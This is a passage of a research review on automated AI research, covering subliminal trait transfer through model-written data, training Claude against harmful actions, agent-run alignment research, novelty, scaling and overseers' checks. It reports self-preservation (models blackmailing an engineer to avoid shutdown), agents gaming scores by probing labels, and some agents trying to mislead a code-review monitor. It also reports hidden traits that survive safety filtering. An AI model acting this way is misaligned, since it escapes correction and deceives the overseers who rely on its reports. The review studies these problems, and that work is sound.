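A toy model has two parameters, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for cats is b. Training raises the teacher's b by 0.2, so its output on number prompts also rises by 0.2. To match this output, a student with a learning rate of 0.5 raises both a and b by 0.1, and so acquires half of the increase in the teacher's preference. If the student were a different model whose output on number prompts was a − b, matching the same increase would lower b, and so lower its preference for cats.

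The theorem covers only a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) examines those later steps in the small digit network.

For language models, Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed change added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it generated the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Traits that a steering vector could not produce in the original model also failed to transfer, which explains why the experiment works for some animals and not for others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which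 extends the finding beyond text, cites work showing that hiding the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens removes most of the effect.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest when the added set was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also weakened when they removed the usual instructions from the test. Students that had mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers then did so in 12.9%.

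Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when training a whole model. They also found it between models that did not share a starting point, though it was much weaker:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
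| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The increase is in the probability that a student names the teacher's favorite animal, compared with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. Most of these students had only 160 million parameters, and longer training made them worse at ordinary text prediction, so the figures may not apply to large models. Number frequencies alone accounted for much of the transfer in some of these small models. Random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in one model family, but only 5% to 36% in another.

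Tang and colleagues also tested an increasingly common method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every next token. The teacher's preference for an animal passed to the student even when the student's text did not mention that animal. Removing animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it when both models were the same.

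When models generate their own training data, the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it normally share a starting point. In STaR, R-Zero and SEAL, the model learns from text written by itself or a close copy, so any unwanted trait it already has could survive the filtering. The risk extends beyond number sequences. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

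### Teaching values with model-written text

Developers can also use model-written data to improve a model's behavior. In constitutional methods, a developer supplies written principles, and a model uses them to criticize, rewrite or grade answers. The grades can replace human ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning. This approach depends on judging answers being easier than writing them. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the model's current ability to judge limits how much it can improve.

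Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how Anthropic uses such data in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models wrote the text added to training, including dilemmas, answers, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Anthropic supplied the constitution and the instructions for producing the text.

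The first attempt used about 10,000 examples in which Claude faced a dilemma and did not take the harmful action. A language model checked every example, yet training on them had little effect. Later versions worked much better:

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Amount, in tokens | Harmful actions in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude avoids the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
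| Claude also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third datasets show the same kind of good behavior, so a filter based only on the action could not have distinguished them. The researchers got the better explanations by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, then removing them before training. Filtering with the model that normally graded Claude's answers worked even worse than the first attempt, apparently because that model also judged these situations poorly.

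The advice dataset is the most impressive because it differs most from the tests. In it, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude drafted and improved the users' questions, answered them, and then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the final rewrite, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%. When Claude didn't improve the questions, the rate rose only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Most of the gain therefore came from Claude revising its own answers against the constitution.

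In another experiment, a large collection of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production Claude model since Opus 4.5, which took no harmful actions in these tests. It also changed other parts of its training, so the techniques may not be the only cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, also had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

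## Research agents that work as people do, and how new their ideas are

Most of the good evidence about human-like research agents comes from problems with a numerical score, which allows a direct comparison with people. Agents have beaten people on several of these problems, but mostly with ideas that a researcher would recognize.

### Nine agents on one open problem

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. Alignment researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, judged which of two chat replies people would prefer. The student, with 4 billion parameters, had to learn from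 those judgments, some of which were wrong.

The agents tried to raise this score:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" are the two models' accuracies on a test, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

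Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, which could invent new methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their final score may be luck.

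Results on other data are therefore more informative, and they were mixed. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that their way of asking the model for its guesses was too crude, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used in the search.

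The agents had no fixed routine. In earlier trials, a prescribed sequence of planning, coding and testing had worked less well than letting each agent choose its own steps, because an agent that could choose would first run a small test of an idea's main assumption. The agents did need some direction from people. The team progressed faster and reached a higher score when each agent started from a different, loosely described approach. Without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions.

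Wen, Qiu and colleagues prefer agents that work as human researchers do to evolutionary search, because evolutionary search may abandon a whole direction after one bad score. An agent can read the training log, notice that the gradients exploded, change a setting and try again. This is a reasonable argument against searches that receive only a score, but AlphaEvolve's prompts can already include detailed feedback. The team did not compare the two approaches at full scale.

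### One of the discovered methods

A method named Overlap Density recovered 0.75 of the gap. It uses the student to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. The student turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so similar examples have similar embeddings. The method then computes

score = z₁ + a · z₂ + b · z₃ + c · z₄

The four z's are measurements converted to a common scale, and a, b and c are weights. z₁ is how well a simple classifier, fitted to other examples, predicts the teacher's label from the embedding. z₂ is the share of the most similar examples that have the same label. z₃ is higher when those examples are very close. z₄ is highest when the teacher is about 89% confident, on the assumption that very confident labels may reflect a shortcut and very uncertain ones are mostly noise. The method keeps the top-scoring half of the examples,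 balances the two possible answers, and trains the student only on those.

If the teacher prefers reply A in one example but reply B in eight of the ten most similar examples, the label for A is probably a mistake, and the low z₂ makes the method more likely to drop it. The method never requires correct labels.

The researchers call Overlap Density "alien", though its measurements are standard tools in machine learning. They describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive. One idea, which recovered 0.68 of the gap, trains the student on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident in, then on all of them at half the learning rate. The methods became more complex early in the search, then complexity leveled off while the scores kept rising.

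The agents also exploited the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

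### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this work to ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would fix it in a small open model. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

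Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that achieves 40%, 40% and 10% scores 25%, while one that achieves 40%, 40% and nothing scores zero. This rewards a general fix over a trick that works on one test. When the team used a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and made the model worse on a third.

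With several benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly rerunning one method to get a lucky score.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat it as a direct comparison. In a more balanced test, 30 new agent runs started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

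The team also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. This looks better than the April attempt at production scale, but the score probably overstates the improvement because the agent was optimizing for that same audit.

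### How well models choose experiments

Both Anthropic studies measure the quality of an agent's ideas together with its skill at carrying them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, with up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt set the human baseline.

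The main measure compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one-thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models have therefore improved mainly in how quickly they reach a good result. The tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike much research.

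*TasteVal* gives the model a problem, whereas *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested what models choose to study. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Other agents then ran almost all of them. About 66% built on the source paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models ranked the same experiment first in all eight of their runs.

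Language models rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new, and rated 73 of those as also going beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of all proposals that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, far more than the Claude models, so originality seems to depend partly on how a developer trains its models. These judges may disagree with human researchers about what is obvious.

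### How new are the designs?

A common claim is that AI will find things people would not. Testing this requires a measure of how new an idea is. Researchers have tried at least four, and each can give misleading results.

In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 327 human entries for six tasks, such as recognizing bird species and forecasting weather. They divided the methods into modules, listing the choices people had made for each. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. If an agent copies a human design but replaces one module, the distance is 1.

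Six agent systems then worked on the same tasks. Of their designs, 45.3% matched a human design in every module, and another 28.4% differed in only one module. Overall, 96.8% fit the structure the researchers had derived from human methods. The agents equaled or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 test conditions, eight of them on a single task. None of the 23 designs outside the human structure ranked in the top quarter for its task. But the design that produced the best weather forecast, which beat the human record, differed from the nearest human method in three modules.

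The 96.8% figure may understate the agents' originality. A choice that no person had made still counts as inside the structure if it fits an existing module, and the method does not measure smaller changes in code or settings. The figure also has no human equivalent for comparison, because the human methods define the structure and so always fall inside it. Much human research also combines known parts in new ways.

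Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on 36 engineering and AI development tasks and kept each model's best of three solutions to each task, 252 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these whole solutions into eight categories. People then reviewed every solution it had labeled a novel approach, and only three kept the label. The largest category was 111 solutions that added known techniques to a standard approach. Another 16 solutions exploited the evaluation.

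Even the three novel solutions used familiar components. For example, Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving, shifting the current frame accordingly and correcting the remaining errors. The novelty was in choosing this approach for the task. The count of three is probably low, because people checked only the solutions that the model had already labelled novel and would not have noticed any it missed.

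In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied ten contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, each with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions. For every agent solution, a program compared embeddings to find the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 rated how much the agent's approach differed from them on a scale from 0 to 4. Solutions by GPT-5 agents averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human solutions that had earned gold medals. But only 21% of the GPT-5 runs performed well enough for any medal.

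To check the scale, the researchers also rated solutions to the wrong contest, which averaged 2.39. The agents' solutions scored well below that, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents' novelty was not just random difference. But this also means that the scale gives its highest average to solutions that are useless for the task. The human comparison is weak too, because the medal-winning solutions date from after the contests had ended, when their creators could draw on everything others had already tried. And people had validated the model judge on a different question, which was how much an agent's solution differed from its own earlier attempts.

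These results conflict less than they seem to. A score of 1.42 out of 4 is not very high, and a judge could see an unusual combination of known parts as different even if no part is new. In all the studies, unfamiliar designs seldom performed best.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 of their proposals and compared these with human researchers' papers from 2026. A language model checked whether each paper shared its problem, motivation, approach and other elements with similar proposals. On average, the proposals matched the papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals were much more likely to share a paper's problem than its approach.

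A proposal that matches no paper could be a good idea that people overlooked. To find out, eleven reviewers rated 192 papers and proposals without knowing which were which, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Documents | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers that match a proposal | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| AI proposals that match a paper | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Human papers that match no proposal | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
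| AI proposals that match no paper | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

The reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to be the least successful, so most do not look like missed opportunities. But nobody ran the proposed experiments, and the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, which may have affected their ratings. Matching is also a poor measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received the lowest ratings. Most of the six were small or inexpensive, so leading models might do better.

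### Why language models return to familiar ideas

The least familiar products come from methods that do not use a language model to make proposals. Learned optimizers and DiscoRL adjust numbers according to results, a process that does not favor rules people have already written about, although people still choose the inputs and overall structure. Architecture search can also work without a language model, but it usually chooses from parts that people have specified.

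A language model trained on papers and code, by contrast, tends to propose ideas that its training data make likely. If it suggests an unusual approach once in 10,000 proposals, a search with 1,000 proposals has only about a 10% chance of trying it. The first version must then score well enough against familiar methods, which people have refined for years, for the search to keep it.

Yang and colleagues' study shows that agents can reproduce human designs without looking them up. Most of the agents had internet access, but they searched for existing methods in only 2 of 60 test conditions. When the researchers supplied human papers and code, the agents opened 5.4% of them. They still reproduced human designs almost half the time, so the designs probably came from what the models had learned in training. Other systems, such as ASI-Arch, add to this tendency by putting papers in the prompt.

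The alignment agents showed the same tendency. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that follows a 2023 paper. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer the same way under pressure as without it. The agent mainly added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

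In tests on harmful requests, teams that started with five different human ideas explored more widely at first than teams that started with one, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, the variety in all the teams was equivalent to only about 1.3 equally common types of method, out of a possible eight.

The search procedure can move an agent's designs further from human methods. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 both in Codex, an ordinary coding agent, and in MLEvolve, a system designed to evolve machine-learning algorithms. In Codex, at least 68% of its designs differed by at most one module from a human method, compared with 16% in MLEvolve. However, MLEvolve's results were among the worst in the study, so the greater distance from human methods did not lead to better performance.

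Asking for novelty directly worked better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated two of their searches with a filter that rejected any proposal a model judge did not find surprising enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, about the same as the agents' unfiltered winners. The filtered searches matched or beat the originals on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the original, but the one for sycophancy was worse. Each filtered search was run only once, but the results suggest that the models can produce less familiar ideas that work and do not try them first.

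These agents also do well partly because they use familiar ideas. When the same team removed the literature review from a search on sycophancy, the best method achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%, though the team again ran each version only once.

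## How gains grow with compute

One argument for automated search is that it scales, since a company can pay for more trials. But "scaling" has at least three meanings here, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Three meanings of scaling

Returns to search are how much the best result improves as the number of trials grows. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The best of n independent candidates will then be, on average,

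best(n) = μ + σ · m(n)

where m(n) is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. Going from 10 to 1,000 trials roughly doubles the gain over an average candidate, but going from 1,000 to a million adds only another 50%. A search that builds on its winners can do better than this, because each success raises the average of the next batch.

Transfer is whether a gain found on small models holds on large ones:

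full-scale gain = t · small-scale gain

On the same eight tests, ASI-Arch's five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 1.77 points at 340 million parameters and 0.77 points at 1.3 billion, so t, the fraction of the lead that remained at the larger size, was about 0.44. For Mamba2, which people designed, t was 0.55. More search doesn't raise t and may lower it by favoring designs that happen to suit small models.

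Compounding is whether each gain speeds the next. If a gain of g leads to a further gain of r · g, which leads to another of r² · g, and so on, then for r below 1

total gain = g + r · g + r² · g + … = g / (1 − r)

The results so far look like this:

| Route | Does more search bring more gain? | Does the gain transfer? | Does it speed the next gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizers | Unclear: Celo2 beat VeLO on larger models after far less meta-training | Partly: the best version beat Muon at 124 million parameters but not at 1.3 billion | Not tested |
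| Discovered reinforcement learning rules | Probably: Disco103 had more environments and compute than Disco57 and did better | To unfamiliar games, yes; not tested on language models | Not tested |
| Architecture search | More designs beat the baseline, but the best may not improve | Leads often shrink | Not tested |
| Evolutionary program search | Yes, over the 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine | Its best agent also helped other models | Somewhat |
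| Kernel search | Yes, but 2% of Amazon's kernels brought 81% of the gain | Only in proportion to the kernel's share of the work | Very little |
| Model-generated data | For a few rounds, then R-Zero got worse | Absolute Zero helped larger models more | Not for long |
| Human-like research agents | Yes, on problems with a clear score | Mixed: one method gained almost nothing at production scale | No direct test |

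### What limits a search

The cost of a test sets how many candidates a search can try. Suppose a company gives a search 1,000 GPUs for a week, or 168,000 GPU-hours:

| Test | Number of tests | Time for 270 tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a kernel for 10 seconds | 60 million | 45 minutes |
| A 40-minute experiment on one GPU | 252,000 | 7.5 days |
| SmolLM3's main training run, 276,480 GPU-hours | 0.6 | 22 years, at a month per run |

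The last column matters because the best searches build long chains of improvements. Amazon's attention kernel, for example, took 270 successive steps. By the formula above, testing 60 million independent candidates instead of 252,000 gives only about 22% more gain. Nobody can search over full training runs this way, so searches for better training methods use small models and depend on the results transferring to larger ones.

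Noise makes some of the trials worthless. If the random error in a test is s times as large as the real spread among candidates, the winner's real gain is on average

σ · m(n) / √(1 + s²)

When s is 1, the best of 1,000 candidates appears to be 4.58σ above average but is actually 2.29σ above it. With an exact test, the best of 100 candidates would be 2.51σ above average. Running the same 1,000 tests on 100 candidates, ten tests each, would give 2.39σ, so the search would do better with fewer candidates and more repetition. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic flaw in the evaluator, because the flaw affects every test.

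People also define the search space. DARTS could choose among 10¹⁸ networks, all built from a fixed list of seven operations. A language model isn't limited to such a list, though it rarely generates ideas that its training makes unlikely.

A search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse. In a 2026 talk, Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind described research agents that improve early and then level off while human experts keep improving. Air Street Press' summary of the talk, *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), describes one remedy, which is to keep a population of varied ideas, including some that aren't useful yet. The search still needs a way to score those ideas, and Raileanu's stopgap is to have a language model judge what a person would find interesting.

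### Search compared with human-like research

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that follows the scientific method as literally as possible. Before writing code, it must state a hypothesis and predict the score. Afterward, it must explain any gap between the predicted and actual scores. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way of looking at the problem. The system wrote a program that finds the DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The program scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

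The search took about 2,100 model calls, which Smith contrasted with the 2,000,000 programs FunSearch generated for one mathematical problem. The comparison is loose because the problems, models and standards of success all differed, and a call is a much larger unit than a program. The Little Scientist's calls used an average of 106,000 tokens each, or 229 million in total. Divided among two million programs, that would be about 115 tokens per program, roughly the length of a short function. Spending was also fairly similar, at a few hundred dollars for the agent, excluding Smith's own time, and $800 to $1,400 for FunSearch.

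Smith then ran a much better test, with a plan registered in advance, and it overturned the original argument. Different versions of the agent each got 15 scored attempts at the same task with the same model, GLM-4.7. For comparison, Smith collected about 200 attempts that did not use each other's results and calculated the expected best score from 15 of them.

| Method | Best score after 15 attempts |
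|---|---|
| Full scientific routine | 0.794 |
| Independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Repeated attempts with detailed feedback but no routine | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt with only the problem, the scoring, a starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 |

The full routine did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions that worked in a loop failed to beat independent attempts made with the simpler of two prompts. When a version required the agent to make predictions, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and the predictions did not improve with experience.

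The minimal prompt's advantage disappeared on a held-out test with real DNA. The best program it produced scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the full routine and 0.876 for a single independent attempt. Three evolutionary search systems scored between 0.85 and 0.86, and a modified version of one reached 0.882. These scores come from the best of many programs, so such small differences mean little.

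More search sometimes lowered the held-out score. In one run, the score that guided the search kept rising while the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Choosing the winner from a larger pool of independent attempts could also lower the held-out score, because one pool contained a program that did very well on the search's test and badly on the held-out test.

One task and one model are too little evidence for Smith's conclusion that automated research amounts to sampling, selecting and recombining what a model already knows. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts in *TasteVal*, so judgment may matter more with stronger models. It should also matter more when tests are expensive, because extra thinking then adds relatively little to the total cost. Spending $10 instead of $1 on thinking makes each attempt almost ten times as expensive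 if the test costs a cent, but only about 1% more expensive if the test costs $1,000.

Other studies have compared search strategies while holding more of the system fixed. Toledo and colleagues (2025) studied greedy, tree and evolutionary search in AIRA, a system for machine-learning competitions. Greedy search always edits the best program so far, while tree search can return to earlier branches. The search acts through operators, which are basic actions such as debugging or improving a program. According to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026), the more advanced strategies added little when the agents used the operators of an earlier system, AIDE. The operators were a key bottleneck, and differences between validation and test scores could lead the search in the wrong direction.

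Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, gave six agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent had 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning research tasks, and the researchers ran everything three times. The table gives the average improvement on held-out tests, as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores:

| Agent | Strategy | Average improvement |
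|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search through stages of research, with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that alternates improving and debugging | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances high scores and unexplored branches | 0.132 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, developed in parallel | 0.132 |

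A very simple greedy agent therefore nearly tied with the most elaborate one. But the evidence against evolutionary search is weaker than it looks from the averages. Autoresearch and OpenEvolve have practically identical averages on 16 of the 18 tasks, and the whole gap between them comes from the other two, one on privacy and one on continual learning. AIRA's low rank is also hard to interpret, because the researchers replaced each agent's own editor, and the AIRA study had found that the editing operators mattered more than the search strategy.

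The best strategy depended on the task. Greedy search ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth of seven where they rarely did. The seventh agent, which Zou and colleagues built, starts with greedy search and explores several branches once progress stops; it averaged 0.208. They designed it after seeing the other results on the same tasks, so it needs testing on new tasks.

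FML-bench matches agents' budgets by number of experiments and does not limit how much each agent thinks. Other ways of matching budgets can change the ranking. In the *CompoundingKernel* comparison, the language-model controller beat tree search when both had equal time but not when they had equal numbers of attempts.

### What compounding requires

In the formula g / (1 − r), g is the original gain and r is the size of each further gain relative to the one before it. Feedback adds little when r is small. An r of 0.1 adds 11% to the original gain, while 0.5 doubles it and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. When r is 1, each gain produces another of the same size, so progress continues without new outside help. When r is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

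A search that only saves compute has a very low r. Suppose it saves 1% of a company's compute, and the company uses the saving to run 1% more trials in the next search. In the bell-curve model, going from 1,000 to 1,010 trials increases the gain by about 0.09%. If the next search would have saved 1%, it now saves 1.0009%, so r is about 0.001.

Improving the agent that makes the improvements can have a much larger effect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first agent's edits alone gained 19 points, while the full system gained 30. If g is 19 and the total is 30, r is about 0.37, but this is a rough estimate because there were few runs. But in Weco's test of AIDE², the improved agent did not raise the best result.

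The value of r may fall as the easy improvements run out, or rise as models take over more of the research. The time each round takes matters too, since even an r above 1 would produce slow progress if every round required a year-long training run.

### Acceleration across whole laboratories

An AI company also gets a steady supply of new gains from its researchers and additional computing power. If these alone would produce progress at a speed of 1, feedback raises the speed to 1 / (1 − r), so an r of 0.5 would double it.

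The most detailed public estimate of such a speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark index gave a speedup of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

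METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall speedup is 2, AI alone would account for a speedup of 1.8, which corresponds to an r of 0.44. This translation is rough at best, because it assumes that AI contributed nothing before and that the feedback has already had its full effect. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

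Doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model in which the two are equally important,

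speed of finding methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

so tripling the speed with the same experiment compute takes nine times as much labor. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, gives a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now because ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

Measures of code output give a lower figure. METR (2026) estimated in a July note that eight times as much code would make a researcher about 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive, assuming coding used to take half of the researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the rest. In Cotra's model, with 2.8 times as much labor, researchers would find methods 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by only about a third. Either AI helps a lot with work other than coding, or the true acceleration is less than twofold.

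Progress can also speed up without compounding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speedup in three of four measures. A pair of straight lines predicted those three best, and the change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A single important invention can produce a bend like this, whereas compounding should make the line keep getting steeper.

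In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes a capability index that rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, however, the company's chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a lot of the work needed just to keep progress steady.

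Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If so, Cotra's lower figures are more plausible, because faster research would speed up overall progress more. For example, if better algorithms had been contributing four times as much as training compute, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double overall progress, which would take about five times as much labor. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so additional automated researchers would still compete for GPUs.

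This evidence does not show how much each route contributed. METR's public report has no separate figures for the stages of training, and a benchmark index measures only the finished model, which combines new data, kernels, training methods and human decisions. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, which suggests that much of the speedup came from AI helping people rather than searching independently. To separate the routes, a company would have to train otherwise identical models, leaving out one route each time, and each comparison would require a large training run.

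## Whether overseers can check the results

METR could assess Anthropic's progress because it had access to the company's data and staff. An overseer who has to approve a particular change, such as an engineer or an outside auditor, can inspect the reasoning behind the change, the change itself, the evaluator that accepted it, and the behavior of the resulting model. How much of each the overseer can inspect depends on the route.

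### Four things to inspect

Written reasoning is useful mainly because an overseer can compare it with what the system did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in their study of ten alignment failures, made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training. The agent could not edit the paper after seeing the results, which prevented it from inventing a justification later. A monitoring model then compared the paper with the code and rejected any method that differed materially from its description. In 8 of the 39 cheating cases, the agent tried to mislead this review. The researchers caught these attempts by scanning the full records of the agents' work, including their private reasoning. Meta-training leaves no comparable record, because its adjustments come with no stated reasons.

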